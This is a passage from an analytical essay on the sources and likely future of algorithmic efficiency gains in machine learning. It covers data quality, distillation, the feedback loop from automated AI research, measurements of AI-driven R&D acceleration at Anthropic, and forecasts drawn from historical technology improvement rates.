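Josephson estimates the gains from such advances at 10x to 50x or more in large models, but the estimate relies on published results because the team tested only one model size. The experiment is good evidence that some successful methods don't help small models, but it can't show how fast their benefits grow with model size.

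### Better data

Loss is a poor way to compare training data because it depends on the test text. A model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well and internet forums badly. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran no experiments on data, so their results are compatible with data being very important for what models can do.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data accounts for a large share of what people call algorithmic progress. He compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3, which have almost identical architectures even though Qwen3 is far more capable. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and closer to the tasks people care about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's data also included vast numbers of synthetic problems in mathematics,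 programming and general knowledge.

Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposes settling the matter by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small experiment using one published model design and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained the designs on the data sets in different combinations, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data improved efficiency by 12x (1.51x a year) and newer designs by 3.7x (1.24x a year).

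Using the newest data and design together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x, compared with the 44x that multiplying the separate gains would give. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the efficiency gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

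The measured gains also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on a varied data set that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code did worse than models trained on a much simpler one made of pages linked from Reddit, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary English questions. The varied data set might have come out ahead on a programming test.

A developer's own tests of a larger model gave a similar result. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to a new data mixture, before changing the architecture, improved all 13 scores it tracked.

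Even so, the 12x gain may not carry over to the largest models. Most of the data sets that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same crawl of the web. Careful selection helps a small model because it can absorb only a limited amount. A large model can absorb mediocre text as well, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from data selection shrinks with scale, whereas the gain from the Transformer grows.

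### Distillation

Distillation can save a great deal of compute once a larger model has been trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute, a saving of about 33x. Training both models used 103% of BERT's compute.

Distillation probably can't account for all of the fast catch-up. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and those trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. He thinks data and scale dependence are both important, but is not sure that either is large enough to explain the measured gains.

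### Byrnes's itemised account

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the gains by type. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have probably contributed less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He roughly attributes 2x to 3x to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2x to changes they did not test.

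Byrnes puts methods that let a model handle long documents in a separate category. They are probably very important, but he could not find a way to express them as an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would largely miss these methods because the models tested read only 128 word fragments at a time. Byrnes also sets aside changes such as training models to reason at length, which make new things possible and are hard to express as a saving in compute.

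Another category is engineering that makes better use of a particular set of chips. Byrnes guesses that this can speed up a crude first version by about 20x, but the possible speedup is limited. The work continues because developers keep buying new chips and building larger clusters, but the gains don't accumulate.

He suspects that industry estimates count this work twice. One such estimate is the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity doing useful work drops from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting the recovery as a 1.5x efficiency gain, and also counting the full increase in chips as growth in compute, would count the same improvement twice.

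Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of 4x a year implausible because it would compound to 16,000x over seven years. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, since he also cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

To check his account, Byrnes applied it to nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests this could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x better use of the chips, and 8x better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by 40x in total or 1.7x a year. Byrnes chose these factors to fit the known total, so this shows only that his account is possible. Still, 1.7x is close to the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured.

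### Gains in different abilities do not multiply

Yearly efficiency gains compound only if they apply to the same ability. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by 10x on general knowledge in one year, 10x on mathematics in the next, and 10x on programming in the year after. Multiplying the three gives 1,000x, but the compute needed for any one ability has fallen by only 10x. Estimates that switch to new benchmarks as models master the old ones can easily overstate the total gain in this way.

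A gain can also fail to carry over to later models. A filtering method that helps small models may be useless for the larger ones that developers train two years later, but the product of all the yearly gains still includes the improvement it made.

This objection doesn't apply to all the gains. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction are still useful at far larger scales than when researchers introduced them, and Hernandez and Brown measured their 44x gain against a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. But tests that keep the same target for many years tend to give slower rates. Efficiency improved 1.7x a year for AlexNet and about the same for GPT-2 on Byrnes's split, whereas most estimates for recent language models are 3x or more. Scale dependence could also explain the slower rates, because AlexNet and GPT-2 are both small by current standards.

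### Which gains can continue

| Source of the gain | What it depends on | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs | Larger training runs | Only while compute grows, and modern scaling curves already include it |
| Chinchilla correction | An earlier mistake | No |
| Better use of chips | New hardware | Up to a ceiling, which engineers must reach again with each new set-up |
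| Better selection of web text | A stock of unfiltered text | For a while, perhaps with little benefit to the largest models |
| Distillation | A stronger model to learn from | Yes, if somebody keeps training stronger models |
| New data from experts and other models | Money and capable models | Yes, but nobody knows for how long |
| Small changes to architecture and training | Research | Yes, at perhaps 12% to 30% a year |
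| A new architecture with a steeper curve | Research and large experiments | Possibly, but rarely |

The range for small changes comes from the estimates above: 12% a year for the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale, 24% for model designs in Patel and Han's experiment, and about 30% from Byrnes. The three estimates aren't independent, because Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, but none is close to 3x a year.

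If growth in training compute slowed from 4.2x to 1.5x a year, the apparent efficiency gain from Transformers would fall from about 1.7x to 1.17x a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that compute growth will slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reach their limits, and that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years later. Forecasters should therefore not assume that efficiency will keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows.

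Data could keep progress going for longer. Ho thinks better data explains the past year's progress more plausibly than scale dependence does, since training compute grew little. Developers can pay experts to write more problems, or build more simulated websites and programs for models to practise in. The two largest suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion when Millidge wrote. But none of the experiments above measured how much this kind of data improves efficiency. Patel and Han did measure the gain from selecting better web text, though the supply of web text is finite.

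These differences also affect how long a legal limit on the size of training runs would remain effective. Forethought argues that such a limit would work better than a 3x yearly efficiency gain suggests, because much of that gain appears only in larger runs. However, distillation and better data can reduce the compute needed for a known capability without a larger run, at least while a stronger model is available to learn from.

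Scale dependence could also make progress faster than the past suggests. Forethought points out that larger training runs might make new methods worthwhile, just as the Transformer's advantage grew from modest to enormous as models got larger. Such gains would be hard to predict from small experiments. Two innovations account for most of the extrapolated gain since 2017, and two cases are far too few to estimate how often another will appear.

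## Whether automated AI research can keep the rate high

Chip companies needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. AI companies may be able to expand their research much faster, because they can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow. If those copies can do research, a shortage of researchers might not slow progress the way it could in other fields. This is the best reason to think machine learning will be an exception to the historical pattern.

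Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But a copy may do less work than a human researcher. If a model needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

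### The feedback loop

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, but the next doubling is also harder to find. In the research model described earlier, if the returns to research are r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. So

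time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and the rate of improvement stays constant. If r is higher, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is lower, each takes more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Returns to research | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
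|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 480 days | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 150 days |
| 2 | 7.5 days | 84 days |
| 3 | 4.7 days | 73 days |

With returns of 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 81 days, so progress would have to hit some limit before then. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

Even with returns below 1, automation could cause a large burst of progress that later fades. With returns of 0.7, for example, efficiency would improve 32-fold in under ten months and then improve more and more slowly.

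### How large the returns are

Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's estimates of the returns for other kinds of software, such as 1.4 for computer vision. They thought the returns for AI software could be higher, partly because gains from better training methods multiply with gains from post-training and from running models faster. This might raise the returns by up to 2x. New capabilities, which efficiency measures partly miss, might raise them by another 2x. Their best guess was 1 to 4.

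They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments, while this scenario holds the hardware fixed. Outcomes in that range run from a quick fade to an explosion. The adjustments are also judgments, and each is large enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. They acknowledge another weakness in the computer vision figure, which is that it measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently models run.

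The estimate also depends on how fast efficiency has been improving. When growth is steady, the returns equal the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors assume both grow 3x a year, which gives returns of 1. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says using his best guess for efficiency growth, 10x a year, would raise estimates of the returns several-fold. In the formula above, it raises them from 1 to 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3).

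But Ho also gives a reason to think these estimates are far too high. They include efficiency gains that came from training older inventions at larger scale, not from researchers' new work. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year, and a factor of 1.7 comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Researchers' new work then accounts for a factor of only about 1.8, and the estimated returns fall from 1 to about 0.5.

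Ho thinks the net effect of the two corrections is unclear. He leans against an explosion, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

Cunningham and his co-authors describe an extreme version of the problem. In place of effective compute (training compute, T, times algorithmic efficiency, A), they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T,

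where min means the smaller of the two. If T stays fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. Automated researchers could keep inventing better methods and get no benefit until somebody built a larger computer. Real methods probably fall somewhere between the two formulas.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If AI systems produce a hundred times as many ideas but there are no more chips to test them on, progress will speed up by much less than a hundredfold. How much less depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

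Small experiments may not be enough to keep the rate high. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains came from methods that show little or no benefit without a lot of compute. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas work only at large scale. For example, training a model to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

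Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments at that scale. This helps only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative as the largest models grow. They also note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers might find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on prompting and other methods that need less compute.

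Davidson has also argued that algorithmic progress didn't slow even though the world did fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of NVIDIA H100 chips, which is enough to identify many of the methods that work at scale.

DeepSeek's experience partly supports both sides. The company trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A company can therefore make progress with much less compute than its rivals. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still an enormous amount.

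Training time is another obstacle, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30x gain, for example, developers could train three times as fast and still have a 10x gain left to make the model better. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

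A shortage of compute may matter less for progress that comes from data, since AI systems could produce practice problems and simulated environments themselves. Ho thinks this could conceivably sustain an explosion by itself, but doesn't know how far it could go.

Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this could keep progress fast even if software research alone could not. However, this loop depends on power, capital and construction. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

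### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and his co-authors define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. To test for it, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is roughly

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

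The gain is measured in logarithmic terms, and each logarithmic unit of efficiency adds 6.5 index points. With returns of 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and his co-authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

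The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If efficiency improves 10x a year and the returns are 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. If the returns are only 0.5, the threshold rises to about 30%. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones.

Research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless progress has sped up in proportion, the returns are lower than this calculation assumes.

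### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic began publishing its own figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

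Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If the index measured working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if Claude leads many minor tasks that people would otherwise skip.

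METR tried to measure the speed directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees from mid-August to late October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a more specific result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

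METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

A single jump in capability would be weaker evidence of lasting acceleration than a steeper trend. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the publicly released models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that a single jump is no longer plausible once unreleased models are included. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than those in Anthropic's earlier system cards, which were 1.5x or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7x in the card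 for Haiku 5.5, because METR had data on newer models.

Outsiders can't properly check these results. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing evidence makes the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

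Employees' own estimates are much higher. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the polls were informal and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent period look faster.

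Acceleration does not show that the returns to research exceed 1, because Anthropic's other inputs did not stay fixed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work. If METR's results are right, automation has so far more than offset any tendency for Anthropic's progress to slow. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

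### Narrow tasks and overall efficiency

METR's result, like the earlier acceleration in capability scores, does not translate directly into a rate of efficiency improvement. If training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency had been improving 3x a year, scores that rise 1.9 times as fast would imply that efficiency now improves about 28x a year. More likely, some of the acceleration comes from training aimed at the kinds of task in the index. METR cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

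AI systems do best on research tasks with a clear score. Cunningham and his co-authors report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

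Rapid progress on narrow tasks may produce only what Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt, because the parts of training that AI doesn't improve come to make up most of the computation. If AI made half of the computation ten times as efficient every year and left the other half unchanged, total efficiency would improve 1.8x in the first year but only 1.09x in the second. A spurt can also end when the part being improved reaches a limit, such as full use of the chips.

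They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If they are right, AI will help least with the kind of innovation that accounts for most of the extrapolated gain since 2017. Better training data might be an exception, because AI systems could help design the tasks that later models train on.

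According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Letting AI review the code too would remove that constraint, but experiments would still have to wait for chips.

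## From the historical record to a forecast for algorithmic efficiency

The case for expecting efficiency gains in machine learning to slow usually takes this form:

1. The compute needed to reach a given capability is falling exceptionally fast.
2. Exceptionally fast rates of improvement have usually fallen.
3. Algorithmic efficiency belongs with the technologies whose rates fell.
4. Nothing will offset the fall.
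5. Therefore efficiency will improve more slowly over the next few years than it has so far.

None of the premises specifies the size or date of the slowdown, so all of them could be true whether efficiency growth falls from 3x a year to 2.5x in 2035 or to 1.3x next year.

### Whether 3x a year is exceptional

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning improves 3x a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.10. The fastest technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data are DNA sequencing at 0.84, hard disks at 0.58 and transistors at 0.50. The average for all 53 improving technologies is 0.11, a tenth of the rate for machine learning.

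The comparison is less lopsided with other measurements. When OpenAI compared efficiency trends across fields in 2020, it gave doubling times of ten months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density and six years for solar energy. Its own figure for image classifiers was slower than DNA sequencing, at 16 months when the target was AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months when it was that of ResNet-50, a later and better classifier. For language models, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released five years later. The newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge with the same training compute, which works out to a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The lower end of that range, a doubling time of 12 months, would also be slower than DNA sequencing.

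It is also unclear whether compute per capability is comparable with cost per unit. The cost of sequencing DNA includes machines, chemicals and labour, whereas training compute leaves out other inputs to an AI model, such as research, data and any larger model that supplied training examples. But it also leaves out cheaper chips. If the price of computation fell by 25% a year, the cost of the compute for a given capability would fall by 1.39 natural-log units a year, not 1.10.

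A bigger difference is the period measured. Most cost records cover one product for a decade or more. Estimates for AI often start when a model first reaches a capability and switch to a newer capability a year or two later, so they mostly cover the period when developers have the most waste left to remove.

Without the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 1.8x a year instead of 3x. That is a natural-log growth rate of 0.61 a year, which is close to the rate for hard disks.

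AI progress can look slow on a different measure. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) combined results on 8,858 pairs of tasks and data sets into an index of the state of the art. The index doubled every two and a half to three years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten years. But it measures how much the field produces, including new benchmarks, rather than how little compute is needed to reproduce an old result, and there is no reason to expect the two to grow at the same rate.

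Improvement of 3x a year is exceptional compared with manufactured goods, but less so compared with software. Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that 20 software domains have improvement rates of 1.42 or more.

### Whether exceptional rates have usually fallen

In the case histories, the rate of improvement usually fell after the fastest period, partly because those periods were picked for being the fastest. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the average technology's rate was fairly stable, but the sample included too few very fast technologies to show whether the same is true of them.

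Past slowdowns give a rough idea of what to expect. Microprocessor performance lost about half of its logarithmic rate of improvement, and linear programming solvers lost three quarters. Similar losses would reduce growth in algorithmic efficiency from 3x a year to between 1.7x and 1.3x.

The timing is harder to predict. The fast period lasted about four years for memory prices and 14 for linear programming solvers, while transistor costs averaged a rate of 0.50 for 37 years. If machine learning's rate falls by half at some point in the next five years, the total gain over those years will be 27x if the fall comes after one year and 140x if it comes after four. The historical cases provide almost no basis for choosing between these.

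Algorithmic progress in machine learning may also have slowed already without anyone noticing. Ho and colleagues' main model assumes a constant exponential trend, so it could not reveal a slowdown, and their test for a change in the rate stopped at 2020.

### Whether algorithmic efficiency belongs with those cases

Optimisation solvers are probably the closest precedent, since their progress also came from better methods and slowed after some large early gains. If the modest factors in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are roughly right, machine learning also has a fairly ordinary flow of small improvements alongside a few very large ones.

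But solver developers have no equivalent of training data. A better description of one factory's constraints doesn't make the next factory's problem easier to solve, whereas a better collection of mathematics problems can improve every model that trains on it. Solvers also do a fixed job, so customers have little reason to pay for more speed once most linear programs take seconds, but AI developers can always move on to a capability that is still expensive.

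The resemblance to chips is weaker. Clock speeds stalled because of heat, and nobody has found a comparable limit on how little compute a capability requires. But progress in both chips and AI has depended on rapidly growing investment.

The best argument for a slowdown therefore doesn't depend on the history of other technologies, such as hard disks. The Chinchilla correction happened once, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows only while training runs keep getting larger, so a forecaster can predict that these gains will end. The argument is weaker for improvements in data, because nobody knows how much further they can go.

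### Whether anything will offset the fall

Growing investment can hide a decline in what each unit of research achieves, as it did for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

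This growth can't last long. Three more years at 4x would bring Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, and five years would bring it to $41 trillion, roughly a third of world GDP. Investment may therefore support efficiency gains for the next two or three years, but that support will probably weaken within five.

How much the end of this growth would matter depends on how much compute contributes to research. Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard economic formula,

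research output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. Quadrupling K while keeping L fixed would raise output by only 32%. They chose the exponents because American research organisations pay out about 80% of the value they add as wages. The formula fits decades of papers and patents reasonably well, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on chips is a very different kind of research organisation. Compute probably matters more there, so a slowdown in its growth would do more damage.

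Automated research could also offset a slowdown. The evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic makes it hard to assume that nothing will offset one, and that assumption is the weakest premise for the next year or two.

### A forecast from the group average

The shrinkage formula, which pulls a measured rate toward the group average, gives a number without settling any of these disputes.

The 53 technologies have a mean rate of 0.108 and a standard deviation of 0.154. The five fastest have a mean of 0.546 and a standard deviation of 0.183.

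The calculation also needs the yearly noise, K, in machine learning's rate. Nobody has published a long enough series of yearly efficiency gains to measure K directly. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line relation between noise and rate gives a K of 0.86 (0.02 + 0.76 × 1.10). Ten years of data would then give a standard error of 0.27 (0.86 / √10) for the average yearly rate.

The weight on the measured rate is 0.24 for the full group and 0.31 for the five fastest, so the estimates are

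all 53: 0.24 × 1.10 + 0.76 × 0.11 = 0.35, or 1.4x a year;

five fastest: 0.31 × 1.10 + 0.69 × 0.55 = 0.72, or 2.05x a year.

| Assumption | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year persists | 10x | 100,000x |
| 3x a year persists | 3x | 243x |
| 3x, pulled toward the five fastest technologies | 2.05x | 36x |
| 3x, pulled toward all 53 technologies | 1.4x | 5.8x |

The choice of comparison group changes the five-year forecast by a factor of six, and other groups would change it more. Singh and colleagues' six largest digital-computing domains have an average estimated rate of 1.46. Giving that average and the measured rate equal weight would raise the forecast to 3.6x a year, or about 600x over five years. Forecasters can therefore get a slowdown or avoid one by choosing whether to compare machine learning with ethylene and beer or with database software.

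No group is clearly the right basis for the forecast. The full group consists mostly of chemicals, which have little in common with machine learning. The five fastest are more similar to machine learning, but choosing them for their speed inflates their average. Their spread also includes measurement noise, and removing that noise lowers the forecast to about 1.9x.

Neither of the two lower forecasts includes a slowdown, so a forecaster who also expects the true rate to fall would have to lower them further.

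### Problems with the calculation

The noise figure is an extrapolation, because no technology behind the line improved faster than 0.84. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, in which noise grows more slowly than the rate:

K = e^(−0.68) × rate^0.72.

At a rate of 1.10, the curve gives a K of 0.54 instead of 0.86. The line fits better, with an R² of 0.87 compared with 0.73, although the curve's R² is for logarithms. The data don't show which would hold at higher rates. Using the curve raises the two forecasts to 1.7x and 2.3x a year.

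The line also leads to an absurd result: a higher measured rate can lower the forecast. At a measured rate of 10x a year, or 2.30, the line gives a K of 1.77. This puts so little weight on the measurement that the forecast from all 53 technologies is 1.3x a year, lower than the 1.4x for a measured rate of 3x.

The 1.4x forecast has a related problem even at a measured rate of 3x, because the calculation uses the noise of a very fast technology to conclude that machine learning is not very fast. If machine learning's true rate were 0.35, Farmer and Lafond's line would imply a K of only 0.29 and a ten-year standard error of 0.09. Measuring 1.10 by chance would then require an error of about eight standard errors.

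A third problem is the assumption that the group's rates follow a bell curve. DNA sequencing's rate is 4.8 standard deviations above the full group's mean, which should almost never happen in a sample of 53 drawn from a bell curve.

One solution is to apply the formula to the logarithms of the rates. This makes sense because noise grows roughly in proportion to the rate, so fast and slow rates have similar percentage errors. On this scale the 53 technologies have a typical rate of 0.068 and a standard deviation of 0.86, while the error in machine learning's rate is only about 0.25, so the weight on the measurement rises from 0.24 to 0.92.

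| Group and distribution | Noise from the line | Noise from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| All 53, bell curve | 1.4x a year (5.8x in five years) | 1.7x (16x) |
| Five fastest, bell curve | 2.05x (36x) | 2.3x (67x) |
| All 53, bell curve on logarithms | 2.4x (86x) | 2.7x (about 150x) |

With the same technologies and noise, changing the shape of the distribution raises the five-year forecast from 5.8x to 86x. The last row is the most defensible of the three because it fits the skewed data better and does not require a chance error of eight standard errors. It supports modestly discounting the measured rate rather than assuming a return to the ordinary rates of industrial technologies.

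Even this version covers only yearly noise, and the main uncertainty about machine learning is whether researchers have measured the rate properly. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for image classifiers, 1.4x to 8x a year, implies a standard error of about 0.44 in the logarithmic rate, well above 0.27. Measurement errors could justify a larger discount, but some of them, such as leaving out gains from post-training, make the measured rate too low.

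### A forecast with a ceiling

Some forecasters have built the slowdown in directly. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. It started with Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image classifiers, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5x), and multiplied it by a factor for how quickly progress would transfer to more general AI. It then limited the total:

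gain = L × (1 − e^(−v/L)),

where v is what the gain would have been without any slowing and L is the largest possible gain.

Epoch's staff chose the range for L in an internal poll. The median is about 5.2 orders of magnitude, or 160,000x, but the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2.2 to 12. Developers would run out of improvements after a gain of less than 200x at the low end and about a trillion-fold at the high end.

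Under this formula, progress slows very late. When v is a tenth of L, the gain is only 5% lower than it would have been without a ceiling. With the median ceiling and an initial rate of 3x a year, progress would barely slow for nearly nine years, so the gain over the first five years would still be 243x. Progress would then go from almost full speed to a near standstill in about four years.

The saturating curve introduced earlier, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the remaining headroom, would give a five-year gain of 82x from the same starting rate and ceiling. Efficiency would by then be improving by only 2x a year. Two forecasters who agree about the limit can therefore predict five-year gains that differ by a factor of three because they chose different formulas for approaching it.

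Epoch measures its ceiling from 2023, so it is becoming possible to test. If efficiency has improved by 10x a year since then, it has gained about three of the 5.2 orders of magnitude in Epoch's median ceiling, and would reach that ceiling in a little over two more years at the same pace. If it has improved by 3x a year, it has gained only 1.4. The test is imperfect because the ceiling applies to progress toward transformative AI, while the measured rates mostly come from benchmarks.

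Epoch did not present the model's output as its overall view. In July 2023, Epoch replaced an earlier poll on the rate of progress with the image-classifier estimate, then revised the rate again in October. The ceiling still comes from a poll, and none of the studies of past technologies gives a better estimate of it.

### A forecast that assumed too little

The best-known forecast to assume slow efficiency gains is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected efficiency to double only every two to three years, with total gains capped at a level that depended on the comparison. Her median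 date for transformative AI was 2050.

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She thought this rate was probably too fast for transformative AI. Researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, but they could not measure progress on a system that did not yet exist. Such a system might also need advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement.

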